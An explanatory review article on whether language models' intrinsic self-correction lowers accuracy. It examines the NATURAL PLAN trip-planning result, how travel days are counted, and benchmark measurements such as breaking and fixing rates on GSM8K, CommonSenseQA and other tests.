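# Self-correction of plans by language models: whether it lowers accuracy, and why stronger models may lose more

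## What self-correction means and how it is measured

In self-correction, a language model answers a question and then receives a self-correction prompt, an instruction to check its answer and fix any errors. The method requires no extra training and only one or two more replies. In 2023, several research groups reported large gains from it, but other experiments soon showed that it can also turn good answers into bad ones.

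*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a set of planning problems from Google DeepMind, includes an example of this. A traveller has 14 days and wants to spend five in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence, and to meet a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14. The traveller takes only direct flights, which connect Helsinki with Barcelona and Barcelona with Florence. One itinerary works: Helsinki on days 1–5, Barcelona on days 5–9 and Florence on days 9–14. A flight day counts for both cities, so 16 days of visits fit into 14.

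The self-correction prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4 to identify any error in the proposed solution, and to return the solution unchanged if there was none. GPT-4 replied that the stays added up to 15 days, one too many, and cut Helsinki to four days and Florence to five. The stays actually add up to 16 days, but the trip lasts 14 because each of the two flight days is counted in two stays. The new itinerary breaks two of the traveller's requests. (The paper prints the reference itinerary rather than GPT-4's own first answer, but GPT-4's reply lists the same three stays.) Over the whole set of trips, accuracy fell for every model that Zheng and colleagues tested, and it fell further for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro than for the weaker GPT-3.5. There are several competing explanations for why a better planner would lose more accuracy from self-correction, and distinguishing them requires defining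 some terms.

### Answer, critique, revision

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts. The first asks the model for an answer. The second asks it to critique that answer, typically with wording like "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." The third repeats the original question with the critique attached, and the model writes a revised answer.

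Other experimenters combine these steps. In the trip-planning experiment, the model is prompted to give the error and the new itinerary in a single reply. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) analyses some runs in which the model gives a verdict, KEEP or CHANGE, and a rule then decides whether the new answer replaces the old one. Such details can determine the result. Under a cautious version of that rule, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision. The rule had kept nearly all the original answers, so the unchanged score doesn't show whether the model is good at correcting its answers or prone to spoiling them.

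The source of the critique matters more. Huang and colleagues call self-correction intrinsic when the model relies only on its own abilities, with no outside information about whether the answer is right. The Helsinki case is intrinsic. A separate program can also check the answer. For plans, researchers often use VAL, a validator that follows a plan action by action and reports where it fails. Or the experimenter can compare each answer with an answer key and stop the process as soon as the two match.

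When a reliable outside checker or an answer key determines which answers need revision, the model is never asked to revise a correct first answer. Accuracy can then only rise or stay level, however poor the model is at finding its own mistakes. A gain in this setting shows that the model can make use of another try once its answer has been identified as wrong, but it is not evidence that the model could have found the error alone. Huang and colleagues also point out that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

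### Four outcomes and two rates

Intrinsic self-correction can change right answers as well as wrong ones, so measuring its effect properly requires marking every answer before and after revision. Two rates summarise the results. The breaking rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong after revision, and the fixing rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right.

Papers use different names for the breaking rate and the fixing rate. Zhang calls them the harm rate and the recovery rate. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the fixing rate a "critique score". Instead of the breaking rate, they report a "confidence level", the share of right answers that stay right, which is 100% minus the breaking rate.

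Most papers still lead with one number, the change in accuracy. Zhang's results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a short passage) show how much that number leaves out.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
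| Breaking rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Fixing rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

Both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one broke almost a fifth of its right answers and came out far ahead; the larger one broke about a twentieth and came out behind. The difference lies in what each had to lose. Llama-3.1-8B started with 230 right answers and 1,089 wrong ones, so even a high breaking rate touched few items, while Llama-3.1-70B started with 2,921 right and only 349 wrong. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the larger model is the worse reviser, and on these figures it is the more careful of the two. (The tests differ as well as the models, so the comparison illustrates the measure and does not rank the models.)

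The way papers report outcomes can also mislead readers about the breaking rate. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives each outcome as a share of all questions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from right to wrong on 8.5% of the questions. But it had answered only 11% correctly at first, so its breaking rate was about 77%, nine times the reported figure, even though its overall accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. Presumably many of the correct first answers were lucky guesses, which a second guess was unlikely to repeat.

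### What counts as a plan

Much of the evidence comes from planning, where a program can check every answer. Here, a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when that action is taken and the goal is met at the end.

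The standard toy example is Blocksworld. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, puts the Blocksworld rules into plain English. Coloured blocks sit on a table, and a hand can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table, or stack it on another block. The hand can take a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing sits on top of it. It can stack a block only on another clear block.

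Suppose the blue block sits on the orange one and the red block stands alone. The goal is a tower with red at the bottom, blue in the middle and orange on top. Four actions are enough:

| Action | What must hold first | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Hand empty, blue clear, blue on orange | Hand holds blue, orange clear |
| Stack blue on red | Hand holds blue, red clear | Blue on red, blue clear, hand empty |
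| Pick up orange | Hand empty, orange clear and on the table | Hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on blue | Hand holds orange, blue clear | Orange on blue, hand empty |

A plan fails if it includes an illegal action, such as starting with "pick up orange" while blue is still on top of it, or if it ends without reaching the goal, such as by stopping after "stack blue on red". *PlanBench* counts a six-action GPT-4 plan as a success even though four actions would have been enough, because its validator checks only whether the plan works. The trip-planning problems are stricter because the constraints in each allow only one correct itinerary.

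Models' training text contains a lot about stacking things, so it is hard to know whether a correct plan comes from the stated rules or from familiar text. Mystery Blocksworld is an attempt to separate the two by keeping every rule and replacing the words with misleading ones. In the version printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), picking up becomes "attack", putting down becomes "succumb", unstacking becomes "feast" and stacking becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", a held block is in "pain", and a block on top of another "craves" it. With the blue, orange and red blocks as objects a, b and c, the four-step plan above becomes "feast a from b, overcome a from c, attack b, overcome b from a".

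The disguised version is the same problem to an ordinary planning program, but GPT-4 did much worse on it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4's first answers were right on 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems and 4 of 100 disguised ones. Researchers still use the disguise, sometimes in a modified form. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) replaces the names with meaningless symbols such as "act3". This removes the helpful meanings without adding false ones, so scores on the two disguises may differ.

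### Why self-correction looked promising

Three papers from March 2023 encouraged optimism about self-correction. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's models criticise and rewrite their own output up to four times on seven tasks, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write itself a note after each failure and read it before the next attempt, and reported 91% on a programming test where GPT-4 had scored 80%. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) reported that RCI, a method in which a model "recursively criticizes and improves" its output, raised scores on all eight of the paper's reasoning tests.

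The same papers contained warning signs. *Self-Refine*'s large gains came on tasks such as dialogue, where a judge picks the more pleasing text, and writing sentences that had to include a long list of given concepts. In mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's critique amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. RCI's reasoning tests and *Reflexion*'s question-answering test used known answers to determine when the model should stop.

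The optimism about self-correction was based on results and also on the argument that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Suppose you have a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, and must give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 20 points there are about 3.5 billion colourings, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid one for every large graph. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each line once. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this kind of gap to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most theorists expect that the answer is no. If language models also find checking easier than solving, a model that cannot reliably produce a right answer might still recognise a wrong one, and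 reviewing its answers should help.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) doubted that the formal difficulty of a task affects how well a language model performs it. Complexity theory counts the steps of a procedure that is guaranteed to be correct, but a language model asked to check a graph colouring may not run that procedure. It writes text that resembles a check, and the text can include lines that are not in the graph. On their view, the model does something closer to approximate retrieval from its training data. This has become less convincing as a full account of language models, now that they write proofs for olympiad problems. But the objection needs only the weaker premise that a model may carry out an easy procedure unreliably, as GPT-4 did when it added five, five and six incorrectly.

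Self-correction is also difficult because solving and checking draw on the same abilities. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites several studies in which a model's skill at judging solutions to a problem rises with its skill at solving that problem. If so, a model is worst at checking its answers to the problems it is most likely to get wrong. Some questions have no short checking procedure at all. For example, a model that misremembers a date can only check it against the same memory.

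Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the idea directly. They sampled several answers from a model, had the same model pick the best, and compared its pick with a random draw from the same answers. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the pick was not significantly better. Some of these tests were too small to be conclusive, but one used almost 18,000 trivia questions. On those questions, LLaMA-2 7B scored 37.1% with random draws and 20.2% with its own picks, while the much larger LLaMA-2 70B scored about three points higher with its own picks than with random draws.

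Newer models do better, at least when there is something definite to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to olympiad-level problems from three leading models and had mathematicians mark every step. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, but when it judged whole solutions, its accuracy averaged 78% across correct and incorrect ones. Guessing would give 50%. Weaker judges passed nearly every step. Stav and colleagues tested self-correction on the kind of logic puzzle the complexity argument is about, in which a model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. All five models improved, and none changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

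Some models are better at checking answers than at finding them on some tasks, but self-correction needs more than this gap. In *PlanBench*, GPT-4 produced a valid Blocksworld plan for 34.3% of problems and correctly assessed a given plan, including the reason for any failure, in 58.6%. Checking was easier, but GPT-4 still got about two in five assessments wrong. When a model revises its own work, the harmful mistakes are those where it finds fault with a valid plan.

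## The trip-planning experiment behind the claim

The claim that stronger models lose more from self-correction rests on one graph and two short paragraphs in *NATURAL PLAN*, which Zheng and colleagues released in June 2024. They built the benchmark to test how well language models plan when the request is in everyday English and the prompt contains every fact the model needs, such as which flights exist. Self-correction was a side experiment, and the meaning of its result depends largely on how they ran it.

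### The task and the first answers

The benchmark contains 1,600 problems about planning trips, 1,000 about meeting friends around San Francisco, and 1,000 about finding a free slot in people's calendars. The paper reports self-correction results only for the trip problems.

To make a trip problem, Zheng and colleagues picked between 3 and 10 cities at random from the 48 most visited in Europe and gave each one a stay of two to seven days. They fixed some of the dates, such as a conference in Berlin on days 1 to 4, and used Google Flights to find which pairs of cities had direct flights. The model has to work out the order of the cities and the day of each flight, using only those direct flights. The researchers say they added enough constraints to leave a single solution.

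For the first answer, the prompt contained five other trips with their solutions, followed by the new problem. A program then searched the reply for lines such as "Day 5: Fly from Helsinki to Barcelona" and counted the plan as correct only if the day and pair of cities for every flight matched the reference plan. An otherwise correct ten-city plan with one flight a day late scores zero. Two later papers that use the trips, *Object Aligner* (2026) and *Roles with Rails* (2026), describe the official scoring as a comparison of cities and lengths of stay, in order, which is nearly equivalent.

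The first-answer accuracies were:

| Model | Trips | Meeting friends | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |

GPT-4o roughly matched GPT-4 on the other two tasks but did worse than GPT-3.5 on trip planning. Zheng and colleagues looked at ten of its failed trips and found that seven used a flight that was not on the list and three had the wrong dates. Accuracy on trips is therefore a poor measure of a model's general ability. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-3.5 on all three tasks, so they count as the stronger models whichever task is used for the comparison.

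Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of cities. With ten cities, all five models scored below 5%.

### The fall in accuracy

For the revised answer, the model received a new prompt containing the trip request and a proposed solution. It had to reply in two parts, headed "ERROR IDENTIFIED" and "NEW SOLUTION", and keep the new plan in the same layout as the old one.

Zheng and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of cities, with and without this step. They call the drop significant for all models but give no statistical test, so they presumably mean large. Since the models solved so few ten-city trips even without the step, most of the loss must have come from trips with fewer cities.

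They explain the bigger losses of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in one sentence, suggesting that stronger models "could be over-confident towards correcting its own solutions when prompted", and refer the reader to an example in the appendix. They also note that the drop fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that self-correction can lower accuracy on reasoning problems. That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because four people, including Zheng, co-wrote both papers.

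### Three repairs of one correct plan

The example in the appendix is a trip to Helsinki (days 1–5), Barcelona (days 5–9) and Florence (days 9–14). The stays add up to 16 days but fit into 14 because each of the two travel days counts towards both cities. The plan is correct, but all three models in the example reported an error in it.

| Model | Error it reported | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The Florence visit starts on day 10, when it should start on day 9 | Helsinki 1–5, Barcelona 5–10, Florence 10–15 |
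| GPT-4 | The stays add up to 15 days, one too many | Helsinki 1–4, Barcelona 5–9, Florence 10–14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 5 has two uses, and there is no direct flight from Helsinki to Florence | Barcelona 1–5, Florence 6–11, Barcelona 12–13, flight to Helsinki on day 14 |

GPT-3.5 misread the plan, which has the traveller in Florence from day 9. Its repair moved the start of the Florence visit to day 10, which created the fault it had reported, and extended the 14-day trip to day 15.

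GPT-4 reported one surplus day and then removed two. Removing two is correct if travel days count only once, since 16 minus 2 is 14. But the new plan is marked wrong because the second flight is on day 10, one day later than in the reference plan. The first flight, from Helsinki to Barcelona, is still on day 5, as in the reference plan. Under the benchmark's way of counting, this gives Barcelona six days and Florence five, when the traveller asked for the reverse.

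Gemini 1.5 Pro made two criticisms of the plan. The first treats the shared travel day as a conflict. The second is true but irrelevant, because the plan has no flight from Helsinki to Florence. To remove the supposed conflict, Gemini gave each flight its own day and ran out of days. In its revised plan, the traveller goes to Barcelona twice and reaches Helsinki, which was supposed to get five days, on the last day.

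The stronger models' replies sound no surer than GPT-3.5's, although one might expect them to if over-confidence explains why those models lost more. All three models state their error with no hint of doubt, and GPT-3.5's claim is the one that a glance at the plan would have refuted. GPT-3.5 misread a date, which might not happen again on the next trip, whereas GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both objected, in effect, to counting a travel day for two cities. That objection applies to every correct plan in the benchmark.

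### Counting the travel days

A trip to *n* cities involves *n* − 1 flights, and the reference plans count each flight day as a full day in both the city the traveller leaves and the city the traveller reaches. So for every trip:

total of the stays = length of the trip + (*n* − 1)

The stays in the three-city Helsinki trip add up to 16 days, although the trip lasts 14, because each of the two flight days counts toward two cities. With ten cities, the stays exceed the trip by nine days. A model that counts each travel day only once will calculate that every correct plan is too long, by more days when there are more cities. If GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro had consistently made this mistake, it would have rejected all its correct plans. The single printed example is not enough to tell how often either model did so.

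The request never states the rule, and a person who had seen no solved examples might well reply that the numbers don't add up.

Several other models have made mistakes on the same point. One of GPT-4o's failed first answers in *NATURAL PLAN* concerns an eight-day trip with four days in Berlin, three in Munich and three in Dubrovnik. The reference plan has the flights on days 4 and 6. GPT-4o put them on days 4 and 7 and ended the trip on day 10, because it counted each travel day only for the city the traveller was leaving. It made this mistake even though its prompt included five solved trips.

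*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) prints two attempts by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to plan an 18-day trip whose stays add up to 23 days. In one, the model wrote that the total was too high and that some stays might have to overlap, and its plan met every constraint. In the other, it wrote that the traveller could not be at both a show in Bucharest and a conference in Dublin on day 10, although that was the day of the flight between the two cities, and its plan met none of the constraints.

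The clearest evidence comes from newer models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.4 on the benchmark. It scored 85.3% on meeting friends, 82.9% on calendars and 5.3% on trips. Inspecting trip answers by hand, they found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a travel day only for the city of departure. They call the reference plans ambiguous on this point and attribute the low scores to the mismatch. Their comparison is small, with three runs of 50 problems, and they used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan agreed with the reference. But judging the same trip answers three times changed the score by only two points, far too little to explain a gap of almost 80.

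In the same test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4% on trips. So a model can work out the rule, and the task is then easy for a recent model. A low trip score may therefore reflect a different way of counting days more than weak planning.

### What the self-correction prompt left out

The first prompt didn't state the rule, but the model could infer it from the five solved trips, which all showed stays that shared their travel days. The published self-correction prompt contains no solved trips, so the only material in it from which the model could infer the rule is the plan under review, which the model is told to check for errors.

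In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of solved examples in the first prompt and tested on a fifth of the trips. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.7% with one example and 39.9% with 800. In the main experiment, which used a different test set, it scored 34.8% with five. Some of this improvement may come from learning the layout that the scoring program checks for, but Gemini clearly needed more than one example to do well.

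The self-correction run therefore seems to have changed two things, adding a request to check the plan and removing the examples. A model that rewrote its plan had less help than it had the first time, so its accuracy might have fallen even if it was not at all overconfident about its corrections. This is an inference from the published prompts, since Zheng and colleagues did not test it. Two extra runs would have helped to test it, one with the five solved trips added to the self-correction prompt and one in which the models planned each trip from scratch without them.

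The missing examples only partly excuse the models' mistake, because a careful checker could have inferred that a travel day counts towards both cities. The plan under review puts Helsinki on days 1–5 and labels days 5–9 as five days in Barcelona, so it counts day 5 twice. If travel days counted only once, no plan could satisfy the request. In the printed example, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both failed to infer the rule and rewrote the plan. The mistake could be over-confidence, which suggests using a more cautious model. It could equally be a failure to work out an unstated convention, which suggests adding a sentence to the prompt.

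The reply format may have added to the problem. The instructions tell the model to repeat the plan if it is correct, but the first heading it has to write is "ERROR IDENTIFIED", and there is no place for a verdict such as "correct". Because a language model generates each word based on the ones before it, a model that has written an error under that heading is likely to produce a plan that repairs the error, whether or not the error is real. A model that is better at following instructions might also be more likely to fill in the form as it stands, which would make the stronger models lose more accuracy even without any difference in confidence. Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as "stronger instruction-tuned models", meaning that the developers trained them to follow the instructions in a prompt. This explanation is also an inference, because they did not try a neutral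 heading.

The form of the prompt is unlikely to be the only cause, because models sometimes spoil valid trip plans without being asked to check them. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of constraints that GPT-4o's plans satisfied as its reasoning grew longer. The share peaked at a medium length and then fell slightly, which they attribute partly to the model altering valid plans.

Other ways of revising have produced gains. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 20.3% to 29.7% on a different set of planning problems in English. On the trip-planning problems, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, used an outside checker to tell Gemini 1.5 Flash which constraints its plans broke. Its accuracy was 74.4% after many rounds of revision, against 20.6% for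 a single attempt. So a model from the same family could repair trip plans when it was given real errors to fix.

### Problems with exact matching

The scoring program recognises a flight only if the line contains the word "Day", a number, and the phrase "from" one city "to" another. A revised plan that has the traveller "take the morning flight to Barcelona" on day 5 could be correct and still fail. Zheng and colleagues write that they relied on solved examples to keep replies in the right format, but the self-correction prompt they used when they measured the drop has none. They did tell the model to keep the format of the proposed solution, and the three printed revisions mostly do, but the paper doesn't show how many of the others did. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found that in this kind of experiment, changes in whether a program can read the answer can be mistaken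 for changes in reasoning.

The single reference plan is also a problem because, according to Zhang and colleagues, many trips in the benchmark have several valid itineraries, for instance with the cities in a different order, and exact matching gives all but one of them zero. They don't say how many trips this affects. They replaced exact matching with a program that checks each constraint. Two of them reviewed 100 of the program's reports by hand and agreed with 95.

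If Zhang and colleagues are right, some plans that Zheng and colleagues counted as spoiled may have changed from one valid itinerary to another. A stronger model would have more chances to lose marks this way, because more of its first answers matched the reference and more of its rewrites would presumably be valid. But the same flaw also lowers the first-answer scores, and a revision can also turn a plan that didn't match the reference into one that does. We would have to check the plans themselves to know which effect was larger. The flaw doesn't affect the Helsinki example, because the two available flights link the cities in a line, the traveller has to end in Florence, and all three revisions break the request.

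### Missing measurements

The paper has no table of accuracies after self-correction, so readers can only estimate the size of each loss from the curves. It also doesn't give breaking or fixing rates, so a fall in accuracy could come from breaking a few correct plans and fixing none, or from breaking many and fixing almost as many.

Zheng and colleagues compare the models' losses in percentage points, but the models started from different accuracies. GPT-3.5 started at 7.3%, GPT-4 at 31.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 34.8%, so GPT-3.5 could lose at most 7.3 points. If the self-correction prompt had ruined every correct plan, GPT-4 would have lost about four times as many points as GPT-3.5. Reporting each loss as a share of the model's initial accuracy would account for this difference, but the paper does not do so.

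GPT-4o could have been an informative case because it is a capable model by most standards but started at only 3.7% accuracy on trip planning. If over-confidence in revisions grows with general ability, GPT-4o should have revised a large share of its few correct plans into incorrect ones, though the drop in percentage points would have been too small to notice on a graph. The paper's text gives no self-correction result for GPT-4o.

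Zheng and colleagues did not measure confidence either. They recorded only whether the final plan matched the reference. Testing their explanation would require an estimate of how sure each model was about the errors it reported, such as a stated probability, and the share of those errors that were real. A model is over-confident if its confidence exceeds that share, and more over-confident than GPT-3.5 if the difference is larger than GPT-3.5's.

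## Tests of first and revised answers in mathematics and question answering

Most researchers who have compared first and revised answers used mathematics problems and factual questions, where short answers are easy to score and the score doesn't depend on how travel days are counted. Their results still disagree. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks, and much of the rest comes from differences in the quality of the first answers, since revision looks better when the first answer is poor.

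### The 2023 experiment

Huang and colleagues released their experiment in October 2023, eight months before the trip-planning one, and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They chose three question sets on which earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They took 100 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining several facts, and had the models answer from memory.

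GPT-3.5 answered every question. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4, the later GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 200 random questions from each of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. Each model then went through up to two rounds of intrinsic self-correction.

| Test | Model | First accuracy | After one round | After two rounds | Loss in points | Loss as a share of first accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
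| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 6.5 | 7% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 2% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 1.2 | 2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 25.5 | 41% |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4-Turbo | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 1.0 | 1% |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 2.0 | 2% |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 34.0 | 45% |
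| CommonSenseQA | Llama-2 | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 27.5 | 43% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.0 | 4% |

GPT-4 lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and HotpotQA, as it did in trip planning. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost more, dropping 34 points to GPT-4's two. Llama-2, the weakest model on both of its tests, lost about four times as many points on GSM8K as GPT-4, the strongest. So the stronger model loses more in some comparisons and the weaker model in others, whether losses are measured in points or as shares of initial accuracy.

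Some of these losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by only three questions out of 200. GPT-4's fell by 13, which is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5's fell by 1.2 points, or about 16 questions, but it changed its answer on roughly 330, so the small net loss combines many changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

The wording of the self-correction prompt also differed between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which assumes that there are problems. The default prompt for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 said that the answer might be correct or incorrect. The cleanest comparisons are therefore within each pair. Results were mixed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the other pair the weaker model, Llama-2, lost far more accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo on both tests. Huang and colleagues tried two other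 wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy after two rounds was always lower than that of the first answers. Llama-2's GSM8K score after one round ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% depending on the wording.

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that eating two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5, would cost $75, then reported a mistake in its calculation and changed the answer. This kind of error is easier to make on CommonSenseQA, where a model told to find a problem can switch to a wrong option that seems relevant to the question, as many of them do. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their answers more often, which Huang and colleagues suggest may reflect higher confidence in those answers.

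### Stopping when the answer is right

The RCI paper by Kim and colleagues reported improvements of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA. Its procedure stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so it never changed a correct answer and the breaking rate was zero. Any wrong answer that became correct by chance counted as a gain.

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without an answer key. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose by two percentage points with the key and fell by 6.5 without it.

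The gain on CommonSenseQA requires little skill at correction. Each question has five options, so if a procedure rejects a wrong answer and allows two more tries, picking at random from the remaining four, without repeats, fixes half the errors. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, within two points of what it achieved by criticising its own reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0% to only 85.5%, while two random tries would have raised it to about 91%. Presumably GPT-4 often kept its wrong answers.

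Random guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, because a random number is almost never right. But GPT-3.5 might have fixed just as many of its errors, about 35%, by solving the problems again without any critique.

### Equal cost and equal prompts

One round of self-correction takes three replies from the model, and two rounds take five. The same number of replies can instead be used for majority voting, which means sampling several independent answers and keeping the most common one.

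Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, a relative of self-correction, using the same number of replies for each. In the debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 each answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own. On the full GSM8K test, a single answer scored 76.7%. With six replies, one round of debate scored 83.2% and majority voting scored 85.3%. With nine replies, two rounds of debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helps because it pools several answers, but that majority voting pools them better.

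They didn't compare voting with self-correction by a single model, but voting would probably have done better. Voting over three replies scored 82.5%, almost six points above a single answer. One round of self-correction also takes three replies, and in their separate test of GPT-3.5 on the same problems it lowered accuracy slightly. Even where self-correction raises accuracy, the extra replies are justified only if it does so by more than voting would, and few of the newer tests check this.

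Self-correction can also produce a gain by making up for an unclear first prompt. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say to use them all, but the feedback step asked the model which ones were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with a newer GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, first answers covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

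*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, classifies comparisons of first and revised answers as fair only if they start from the best first answers the model can give. The trip-planning experiment instead put the revised answers at a disadvantage, because only its first prompt included solved examples.

### Newer tests with opposite results

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) repeated the three-step procedure on more recent models and harder questions. Their benchmark has 1,340 problems from ten university materials science textbooks. One problem is to find the minimum yield strength of a steel, given its stiffness and the energy that a spring must absorb. Answers are numbers or formulas, so a model can't choose from a list of options. They tested self-correction on five models that don't reason at length before answering. The results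 below are for the 1,025 problems without images.

| Model | One answer | With self-correction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 68.8% | 66.9% | −1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 67.3% | −1.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.4% | 67.7% | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 62.8% | −4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.3% | −1.3 |

The single answers come from separate runs, so chance differences between runs affect these changes. Comparing first and revised answers within the same run avoids this problem and shows that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 points. The final scores imply that the five models together changed about 10% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 14% of their wrong ones. They still lost accuracy because they had roughly twice as many right answers as wrong ones. For the same reason, the loss was largest on easy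 questions, at 2.6%, compared with 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The models' first scores are too close together to show much about whether stronger models lose more. Letting the models write and run Python code worked better, raising four of the five scores by 0.7 to 2.7 points and leaving GPT-4.1's almost unchanged.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, covers seven tests with about 100 questions each, and they report that self-correction substantially improves accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The method closest to Huang and colleagues' procedure is RCI, which they ran without outside tools. Averaged over nine models, its scores were:

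| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 92.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 75.1% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| AQUA (multiple-choice algebra) | 61.2% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7% | 60.1% | 67.5% |

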